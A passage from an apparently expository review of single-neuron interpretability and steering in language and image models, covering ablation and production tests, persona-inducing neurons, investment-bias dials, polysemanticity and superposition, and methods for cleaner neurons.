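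Two units stood out because removing one caused many more mistakes with singular subjects, and removing the other caused many more with plural subjects. These mistakes occurred mostly in sentences where the network had to carry the subject's number past other words. Many other units carry a noun's number, but they lose it when the next noun arrives. The effect of removing the two units therefore depends on the sentences in the test. If Lakretz and colleagues had tested only sentences like "the child waits", they might have concluded that no single unit mattered.

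The choice of measure matters just as much, as an argument about image classifiers showed. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit for how strongly it prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its mean activation on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues removed units and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost. If so, neurons with an obvious meaning may get attention mainly because they are easy to describe.

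Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the importance of individual units in CNNs via ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity does little to predict how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But removing a unit seriously reduced accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity was a good predictor of that loss. These findings are compatible because a large loss on one class has little effect on the average. Suppose a network is tested equally often on each of 1,000 classes, and removing a unit cuts its accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% without affecting the others. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

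In text, too, perplexity or BLEU over a whole test set could barely change even if the model completely lost some rare construction, so an ablation test should measure the property in question. It should also check other properties, because a neuron that everything depends on, like neuron 4 in the example, will appear necessary for any property we test.

Passing the need test is thus decent evidence that a neuron matters, but failing it is only weak evidence that the neuron doesn't. Antverg and Belinkov could often set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero without changing BERT's output. BERT only had to reproduce words that were in its input, and it evidently had more information than it needed. In 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the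 fact. Each neuron may contribute something without being indispensable.

Zero isn't always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is near 0.8 on nearly all text, setting it to zero lowers it by about 0.8, and any resulting errors could come from that shift rather than from losing the information the neuron carries. Replacing the activation with its average avoids most of this problem.

### Setting a neuron to get a chosen result

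A production test should change the neuron and count how often the intended property appears. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, offers a careful way to choose the new value. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". They then ran the prompt again with "man" in place of "nurse" and recorded the value of one neuron. Finally, they went back to the original prompt and changed only that neuron to the recorded value. (Their neurons are also coordinates of a layer's output.)

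If r is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", the effect of the neuron is

effect = r(after) / r(before) − 1

An advantage of this method is that it only gives the neuron values it would have on some ordinary sentence. Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

A large effect in this sense can leave the generated text unchanged. If "he" rises from 4% to 6% and "she" falls from 40% to 30%, r doubles and the effect is 100%, but greedy decoding would still produce "she". Pronoun probabilities are enough to show that a neuron influences the model's gender associations, but showing that it controls them in written text requires generating text.

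Antverg and Belinkov directly compared removing a property with producing it. For Spanish gender, they took 50 coordinates in layer 2 and shifted each one from its mean for one gender towards, and usually well past, its mean for the other. They moved the highest-ranked coordinate by eight times the difference between the means, and lower-ranked ones by progressively less, down to zero. The model then produced the same word in the other gender in 37% of cases and made a different mistake in another 12%. When they instead set the same 50 coordinates to zero, the model never produced the other gender, and only 1% of its predictions were wrong.

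So a set of neurons can fail the need test completely and still produce the property reasonably well. Suau and colleagues likewise found that forcing topic units added a topic, while zeroing them didn't remove it. Studies that judge neurons only by ablation may therefore overlook some of the most useful ones for control.

The 37% came from the simplest of three rankings, which sorts coordinates by how much their means differ between the two genders. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 coordinates, and the bell-curve ranking reached 25% with 80. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the simple ranking tends to pick neurons the model uses.

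That may be right, but the comparison gives the simple ranking an advantage. The intervention shifts each coordinate in proportion to the difference between its means, so ranking by this difference also selects the coordinates that shift the most. A coordinate that averages 0 on masculine words and 4 on feminine ones moves four times as far as one that averages 0 and 1, even if the second separates the genders more reliably. The simple ranking might have won because its total shift was larger. A fairer test would scale the shifts to the same total size for every ranking.

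Bau and colleagues also chose their neurons by how well each one predicted the property, so a poor ranking may partly explain their low success rates with number and gender.

### Strange replies from ordinary neurons

Production tests count how often the intended property appears. Much of the recent interest in single neurons comes from looser evidence: someone changes a neuron's activation and the model writes something striking. The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how common such outputs are. It raised and then lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-8B, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. The model answered "I am a smallpox virus" when the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised.

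In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Since each neuron has only two replies, at least 17,110 different neurons produced a persona.

If someone picks ten neurons at random and tries both raising and lowering the activation of each, they get 20 replies. At a rate of 3.9% per reply, and treating the replies as independent, the chance of at least one persona is 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%. With a hundred neurons, we would expect seven or eight personas. A screenshot of a reply written as if the model were a virus is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron represents viruses, unless we also know how many neurons the person tried.

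The doses help explain the strangeness. The experiment used the strongest dose that gave a coherent reply, starting with a vector 1.25 times as long as the residual stream typically is at that layer and going down to 1, 0.75 and 0.5 if the reply was incoherent. Later layers rescale the stream before they use it. If the added vector is at right angles to a stream of length 1, the total length becomes √(1 + 1.25²), or 1.6. Rescaling then leaves the original content at 62% of its former strength and the added vector at 78% on the same scale. At this dose, one fixed vector outweighs everything else the model has computed when it answers a question about itself. At a dose of 0.3, the original content would keep 96% of its strength.

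Under these conditions, a neuron that promotes medical words could plausibly produce the answer "a smallpox virus", since the question requires the model to name something. Before calling it a smallpox neuron, we would want to know whether it is active on text about smallpox and how it affects the output on other prompts, but the library used only one prompt.

Some of its other limits affect the count. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled all the replies, and no human checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when the computer processes the same prompts in different batches, presumably because this alters the rounding of the arithmetic. Clear personas were more stable: of 580 rerun in three different batch arrangements, 536 reappeared. The 3.9% is probably a reasonable estimate for this model, prompt and range of doses, but I wouldn't rely on it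 for any other.

Selection can exaggerate such results further. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen repeated the persona test on a model trained only on text from before 1931. Breen searched mainly in the later layers and warns that such samples don't establish how common personas are. A larger search tried 5,984 more pushes and 813 pairs of neurons, and an AI tool then picked out 42 discoveries for being surprising, specific and readable. In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson presents 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B that change which country the model names as the owner of a territory. Benson writes that the example prompts were "chosen to make the neuron's influence visible". Such examples show that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs or what else changes.

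Chawla and Dhiman cite three audits of popular neurons from October 2026, two by N. Watson (*Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure*) and one by Martin Bowling (*I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*). They report that the neurons' effects varied with the dose, the context of the test, and quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They conclude that many published recipes are fragile or nonspecific. They don't give the audits' figures, so we can't tell from their summary what share of the recipes failed.

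Chawla and Dhiman also tried four published neurons, hoping to create a guarded but affectionate chat character. A neuron labelled "Partner" inserted the word "partner", and one labelled "Sleepy" added references to sleep. "Second Guesser" repeated the prompt or broke character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. The test was somewhat unfair, since nobody had claimed that these neurons would make a character guarded, but it shows how easily a neuron that inserts a word can be mistaken for one that changes a personality.

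### Comparing a neuron with random neurons

Chawla and Dhiman designed their experiment to address these problems. They wrote eight pairs of replies to the same messages, one guarded and one eager, and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between the two. They ranked the neurons by this difference multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector, so that the ranking reflected how much each neuron changes the residual stream. This led them to neuron 7515 of layer 9.

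They then tested it on nine new messages, with three replies to each. Three language models rated every reply for distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without knowing which intervention had produced it. They also rated replies made with three random neurons from the same layer, at the same dose:

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
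| Random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

By rater A's scores, changing the chosen neuron raised distance by 1.75 points, while changing each of three random neurons raised it by 0.33 to 0.66. We would therefore get between a fifth and two fifths of the apparent effect from disturbing the model at all. The rest is much too large to dismiss, although three random neurons are few. An ordinary neuron would beat three others a quarter of the time, so the evidence rests on the size of the gap rather than the ranking.

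In conversations, the dose switched between 0.3 and −0.3 on a schedule. The three raters judged that 21, 19 and 18 of the 24 planned mood switches went the intended way. For a random neuron on the same schedule, the numbers were 7, 9 and 8.

The control worked mostly in one direction. Rater A gave the "warm" turns an average distance of 1.55, almost the same as the 1.56 without intervention. The unmodified character was already so friendly that the scale had little room to show more warmth, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the neuron could increase it.

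The neuron affected more than warmth. When someone asked the character for 9 times 6, it sometimes replied "Who cares about math". It gave the right answer in one of three trials at a dose of 0.3, compared with three of three without the intervention and eight of nine with random neurons. An emotionally distant friend might refuse to do sums, so it's debatable whether the refusal is a side effect or part of the property. Coherence ratings fell from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. On ordinary assistant tasks without a character, quality ratings hardly changed.

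The evidence from human judgment was weaker. A reviewer who compared replies blind judged many pairs about the same, but when they noticed a difference, they usually found the reply produced by changing the chosen neuron more distant. Chawla and Dhiman also chose the neuron, and how strongly to change it, after several exploratory rounds, which could exaggerate the effect. They partly guarded against this by using fresh messages for the final test, but they tried only one model and essentially one character.

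### Testing a dial on other companies

Park and colleagues covered more ground with their investment neurons. They gave each model equal amounts of good and bad news about a company and asked it to buy or sell. The model's bias is

π = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

A model that always buys scores 1, and one that buys and sells equally often scores 0.

They first used gradients to shortlist the neurons where a small push would most affect the choice between buying and selling. They then divided 427 companies into two groups. For each shortlisted neuron, they used one group to work out which dose should produce each of several target biases, then applied those doses to the other group. They kept the neuron with the smallest error, which in Qwen3-8B was 0.038 on a scale from −1 to 1.

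Testing on other companies shows that the neuron doesn't depend on a few familiar names. The error of 0.038 is still slightly too low, because Park and colleagues used the second group of companies both to choose the neuron and to measure its error. Measuring the error on a third group would have avoided this bias.

Intervening on the best neuron lowered Qwen3-8B's bias score from 0.575 to −0.010 and changed 29.6% of its decisions. Telling the model about its bias and asking it to weigh the evidence evenly lowered the score only to 0.492. A similar request made Mistral-24B, which had almost no bias to begin with, buy every time.

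A dial could achieve a neutral score by making the model ignore the evidence, so Park and colleagues varied the balance of good and bad news. They fitted the results with

π(x) = tanh(k(x − δ))

where x is the balance of the evidence, δ is the balance at which the model switches from selling to buying, and k measures how sharply it responds. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention moved δ from −0.346 to 0.019 while k changed only from 1.81 to 1.98. The model still responded to the news about as strongly as before. It just no longer bought on bad news. I think this is the most convincing test of specificity in any of these experiments, because it looks for damage right next to the intended change.

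On seven benchmarks of general and financial ability, the largest fall in 105 comparisons with the unmodified models was 1.60 percentage points, and no fall was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Fourteen of the comparisons couldn't have shown any damage, because two models were already neutral and the "neutral" setting left them unchanged. The interventions were also moderate, aiming for biases between −0.3 and 0.3, so these results don't cover stronger ones.

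Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish this general kind of specificity, which covers fluency and unrelated abilities, from the preservation of behaviour related to the target. They point out that researchers have rarely evaluated the second kind. For the investment dial, Park and colleagues don't report testing whether a neuron that makes the model sell also makes it more pessimistic about everything else. But when they let the model search company transcripts before deciding, the intervention increased the emphasis on the downside in its search queries by 88%.

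The neutral setting also differed between tasks, at −11.44 in the original task and −34.42 in the search task. Anyone who uses such a neuron to control text therefore has to recalibrate the setting for each kind of task.

Park and colleagues don't compare the chosen neuron with random neurons. This matters less here than for personas, because general disruption of the model is unlikely to produce a smooth and accurate response across hundreds of companies. But a comparison would help show how unusual the chosen neuron is. In Qwen3-8B, at least five neurons met the requirements, and four of them could move the bias across its whole range. Among 442,368 output vectors, some may well point towards buying without having much to do with how the model normally reaches a decision. Park and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the neuron can control the bias, but much less evidence that it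 is where the model normally represents that bias.

### Scoring the sentiment and translation neurons

By these standards, the two early experiments that made single-neuron control famous do quite differently on the four claims:

| Claim | Sentiment unit | Tense neuron | Number and gender neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | strong, especially on long reviews | moderate | strong for number, mostly examples for gender |
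| Need | classifiers don't need it; untested in the network | untested | untested |
| Production | modest on Amazon, none on Yelp | good in both directions | weak, even with five neurons |
| Specificity | hardly tested | partly tested | poor in the published number example |

The sentiment unit is known mainly for how well it predicts sentiment. The best evidence that it also controls the sentiment of generated text is the modest gain that Adelani and colleagues measured on Amazon reviews. A comparison with other units held at +1 and −1 would have been easy to run and would have shown whether this unit is unusual in controlling sentiment or only in predicting it.

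The evidence for control is stronger for the tense neuron. Bau and colleagues didn't test random neurons here either, but changing random neurons would seldom make the model translate "supported" as the correct present-tense form of the right Spanish verb. A general drift towards one tense can't explain the result either, because the method worked in both directions. It is less clear whether the neuron affects only tense, because the drop in BLEU reflects both the intended change of tense and any damage to other words.

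For number and gender, even production is doubtful, although the plural neuron predicted its property better than the tense neuron did.

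## Do neurons mix unrelated meanings?

Bau and colleagues made "The interested parties" singular by setting the value of one neuron, but a slightly larger value turned "party" into "question". This may be because the decoder also used that neuron for something besides number. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. If most neurons are polysemantic, setting one of them will often add unintended content to the text.

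A neuron is polysemantic if it carries many properties. This is different from a property being distributed, which means that many neurons carry it. If tense were distributed across twenty neurons that each held a twentieth of the information and nothing else, changing one neuron would have too little effect. If a polysemantic neuron held all the information about tense and also detected recipes, changing it might change the tense and add a recipe.

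A polysemantic neuron can be hard to distinguish from one with a single abstract role. A neuron that is active on "islands", "taxes" and "wolves" seems to mix unrelated meanings to anyone who lacks the concept of a plural. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes polysemantic neurons as responding to mixtures of "seemingly unrelated inputs", but whether inputs seem unrelated depends partly on the observer.

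### The early evidence

The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it famous in *Zoom In* (2020). They also described a car detector that seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog detectors in the next layer. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" among the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

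A neuron that looks monosemantic may not be. Researchers usually describe a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that these descriptions change with the dataset, as Shone and Dunlap point out. Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and chess moves. Its top twenty texts would all contain dates in a collection of news stories and chess moves in a collection of chess forum posts, so a researcher who used only one collection would report that the neuron responds to one thing.

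*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the activations of only a few neurons, leaving it little capacity to memorise accidental patterns. The paper describes one neuron that responds only to French text and another that responds to six unrelated short phrases. Language models therefore contain both neurons with a single meaning and neurons that mix unrelated ones, though two examples aren't enough to estimate how common each kind is.

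In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to count interpretable neurons. They had a language model write a description of each neuron, then checked how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure. Human raters also struggled with the small one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

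These figures are very low, but they measure failed explanations. A single description can't fit a neuron with two unrelated meanings, so mixing would cause such failures. A weak explainer would cause them too, and the counts don't distinguish between these causes.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the main theory of why a network would mix meanings. It holds that a network with more features to store than neurons gives the features overlapping directions. The smallest case needs two neurons, A and B, and three features, say praise, French and football. The network places their directions 120 degrees apart:

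- praise: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is neuron A's activation and the second is neuron B's. The next layer detects a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. If the text contains only praise, the activations are (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer detects only praise. The same works for French and for football. Two neurons can therefore hold three features without error, as long as only one is present at a time.

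Neither neuron has a single meaning, however. Changing one of them by hand changes the dot products as follows:

| Change | Praise | French | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A up by 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron A down by 1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Neuron B up by 1 | 0 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| Neuron B down by 1 | 0 | −0.87 | +0.87 |

Someone who knows neuron A as the praise neuron might lower it to get criticism. With neutral text, they would instead get a mixture of French and football, each at half strength. Raising the neuron has a cleaner effect, but only on neutral text. If the text is already in French, the activations go from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer detects praise at 0.5 and French at 0.5. The intervention has added half as much praise as it would have added to neutral text and halved the French.

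This gets worse as more features share the same neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, describes five concepts in two neurons and warns that a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced, they are 72 degrees apart and neighbours have a dot product of 0.31. If "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart" and both of those are present, their sum has a dot product of 0.62 with "apple" but only 0.19 with each of "dog" and "heart". In this arrangement, raising a neuron aligned with one concept by 1 also raises two others by 0.31 each.

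Real networks have far more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.04, so a network can represent many extra features with little interference between any two. But if a neuron overlaps slightly with thousands of features, changing it may still have a noticeable combined effect on text unrelated to the intended feature.

### When a network should share neurons

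Sharing is useful only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three features appears independently in 1% of texts. Of the texts that contain any of them, only about 1% contain more than one, so confusion is rare. If each feature instead appears in half of all texts, half of all texts contain at least two. When all three are present, their directions add up to zero, so the next layer can't detect any of them.

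The theory therefore predicts mixing where there are many features and most of them are rare. A common and useful feature should instead get its own dimension. Nearly every Amazon review has a sentiment, so if sentiment shared neurons with a feature found in 1% of reviews, the two would interfere almost every time the rare one appeared. Radford and colleagues' finding agrees with this prediction, although a feature's dimension need not be a single neuron. In the theory, whether it is depends on the privileged basis.

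Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small artificial networks, where both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons could form. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that finding a polysemantic neuron also isn't enough to establish superposition. The features may instead have directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two features in two neurons are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though there is room for both. A larger network would relieve superposition but not necessarily this misalignment. In both cases, setting a single neuron changes a mixture of features.

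### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, one of the people behind the cat-and-car example and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the group had misread it. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy later layers to two ordinary problems, a flawed architecture and weak tools, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

When the network was retrained with architectural improvements that later designers had adopted for other reasons, but with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons covered particular cars in the larger ones. Under superposition, neurons in the smaller networks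 would be expected to combine cars with something unrelated.

The argument about tools concerns the images researchers used to study neurons. Gao (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturn everything!"), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains that they had an algorithm generate an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to stay closer to real photographs and also looked at what made the activation negative. The cat-and-car neuron now appeared to detect V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the pointed fronts of cars, while round shapes made its activation negative. The dog neurons that seemed to store "car" appeared to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.

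If this is right, the most famous polysemantic neuron has a single abstract role, as the plural neuron does. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers "car" from where it was supposedly hidden, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

Gao also describes a stress test in which Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten remained interpretable but became broader, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing about ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because curves and circles occur in most photographs and the theory of superposition doesn't predict that a network will combine such common features with unrelated ones. The experiments with different sizes of network are more relevant because they involve particular kinds of car, which are much rarer.

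The architectural explanation also limits some of the older evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, for example, finds that neurons describe the image classifier AlexNet less fully and less understandably than its principal components do, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this finding is weak evidence about current language models.

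### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that counted "neuron poles", where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% weren't yet understood. Counting poles is reasonable, but the share of whole neurons with one main job on each side may be lower. If each pole had a 90% chance of having one main job, independently of the other, that share would be 81%, and many of those neurons would have a different job on each side. Raising and lowering such a neuron's activation could affect unrelated properties, so anyone who wants to adjust it in both directions has to check each side.

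The figure also depends on which activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weak activations mostly adds related meanings. Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then branches into related ones. In one case, a neuron for the letters "iy" expanded to the word "diy" and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, unlike the arbitrary combinations of meanings that superposition predicts. This may make neurons easier to study, but it doesn't by itself make them easier to control, because knowing how two meanings came to share a neuron doesn't let us activate one without the other.

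Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) count more meanings per neuron in *NeuronScope*. They used language-model agents to list what activated each neuron and group the results, and found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 groups per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. They designed the first agent to keep every plausible clue, which makes finding several groups more likely. Cammarata counts small related offshoots as part of one main job. He could therefore count a neuron for the *Titanic*, voyages and steam engines as having one job, while *NeuronScope*'s method could count three groups, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

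### Sparse and predictable neurons

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this counting by examining what each neuron does in the network. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

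They first checked how much the weak activations matter. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron that seems to mix meanings because it responds to everything may do so only weakly, in ways the model hardly uses.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and how it affected later neurons, then grouped activations with similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

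They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

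A description can score high accuracy against random text on the first test and still miss a rare second meaning. For example, if 5% of the passages that activate the Colorado neuron are about tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado would miss those. But if half of the test passages activate the neuron, these misses would lower accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The second test is more demanding because it checks activation strength token by token, and it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

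testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents these results rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised in 2021. It is especially relevant to control, since someone who sets a neuron often does so in a context where the neuron would never have been active.

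Another reply tests whether the sparsity holds in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep on every token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons in their own model, or about 18% including an always-active expert that they had left untouched.

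These results qualify the word "sparse" but don't show whether each neuron has one meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure. The results do suggest that researchers may need an unusually large dose to change the text through one neuron. If a model normally relies on hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token, one neuron at an ordinary activation is a very small part of the computation.

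Whether neurons are sparse also depends on what they are compared with. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had introduced largely because neurons seemed to mix too many meanings. About a hundred neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, which is a small share of a model's neurons but far more than one.

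### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns what activates a neuron. To control text, we need to know what the neuron outputs, which can differ from what activates it. Setting the activation by hand adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector, regardless of what the neuron normally responds to.

A neuron could therefore respond to six unrelated phrases and still be useful for control, if it has the same useful effect on the output after each. But a neuron that responds only to recipes might promote both "oven" and the French language, because most recipes in the training text were in French. It would then be less useful for control than its clean activations suggest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines when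 and how strongly the model adds a fixed vector.

In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer would count as polysemantic by its inputs, but it outputs the same word in both cases. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes it more plausible that an output vector has a fixed meaning, even though many layers may process it before the model produces a word.

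They interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to produce one linear map from a layer's residual stream to the words it tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and they propose an improved version that mostly discards them.

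The 1% figure is the most encouraging of these results for control, but it comes from the J-lens, which describes the average effect of a small change, and steering often involves a large one. It also counts only cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts, so it leaves out neurons that add no recognisable concept. Most of the top tokens that Geva and colleagues examined in GPT-2 fitted no concept, so unclear outputs may be a bigger problem than mixed ones.

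Even when a neuron has a clear effect on the output, it may not be the kind of effect a user wants. The "Partner" neuron, for example, only inserted a word, and a neuron that adds "John" is of little use to someone who wants a biblical tone.

The direction of the change also matters. In Shone and Dunlap's example, the neuron adds the "John" vector only when its activation is negative. Making the activation positive would add the opposite vector, which might just make "John" less likely or might promote something else.

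### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Each neuron could have a single meaning even if other parts of the network use superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. In the smallest GPT-2, 36,864 neurons write to 768 coordinates, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another.

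Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. There is some empirical support for this. One method of splitting a model's weights into working parts yielded fewer parts than neurons in the feed-forward layers. We would expect more parts if the layers held many more features than neurons.

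This view would reconcile much of the evidence. The neurons could be nearly as clean as Cammarata believes, while the stream they write to is as crowded as Elhage and colleagues supposed. It would also mean that a neuron's output vector overlaps with many others, so adding a large multiple of it could disturb features unrelated to the neuron's meaning.

Anthropic's researchers still described neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, in a way that depends on the context. They study a side effect of the crowded stream. Because components share so few dimensions, two of them can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together and the connection serves no purpose. Turner and colleagues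 mention that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

Such connections are harmless as long as nobody intervenes on the model. But an intervention can activate a neuron in a context where it is normally inactive, and its output could then affect components that it never affects on ordinary text. This might explain some of the strange replies in the *Neuron Persona Library*, even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. A good test would compare the side effects of raising a neuron's activation on text that already activates it and on unrelated text.

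### Intervening within a range

If a neuron responds to several concepts, its activation value may still indicate which one is present. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were polysemantic, but different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation. The values for each concept often formed a bell curve that overlapped little with the curves for other concepts.

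Haider and colleagues therefore intervene only when a neuron's activation falls within the range for one concept. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on legal text, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 4 on sports, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Setting the neuron to zero only when its activation is between 1.4 and 2.6 would affect about 95% of legal text and almost no sports text, whereas always setting it to zero would affect both. They report that the range method still manipulated the target concept and did substantially less damage to other concepts and to general performance.

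This works well for removing a concept, because the program can use the unmodified activation to determine when to act. Producing a concept is harder, because setting the neuron to 2 instead of 4 adds half as much of the same output vector, and later layers may not interpret the smaller amount as law and the larger one as sport. They might have relied on other neurons to distinguish the two.

Later layers can respond differently to different doses of the same vector. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector to produce four different behaviours at four different doses. Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons behave the same way. But it means that testing a neuron at one dose doesn't establish what it does at another.

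### Training models with purer neurons

Another option is to train a model so that its neurons mix fewer meanings. In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed the softmax linear unit (SoLU), a nonlinear function that multiplies each activation by its softmax share of the layer. If four neurons hold (4, 0, 0, 0), the first one's share is 95% and its value becomes 3.8. If they hold (2, 2, 2, 2), each has a share of 25% and its value falls to 0.5. Both lists start with a Euclidean length of 4, but the first ends with a length of 3.8 and the second with a length of 1. SoLU therefore penalises the network for spreading a feature over several neurons.

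SoLU alone made the model's predictions much worse, so the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's output. That step can amplify weak, spread-out signals again. Some features may therefore have stayed in superposition where they were harder to see, which would make the model's neurons seem to mix fewer unrelated meanings than they did.

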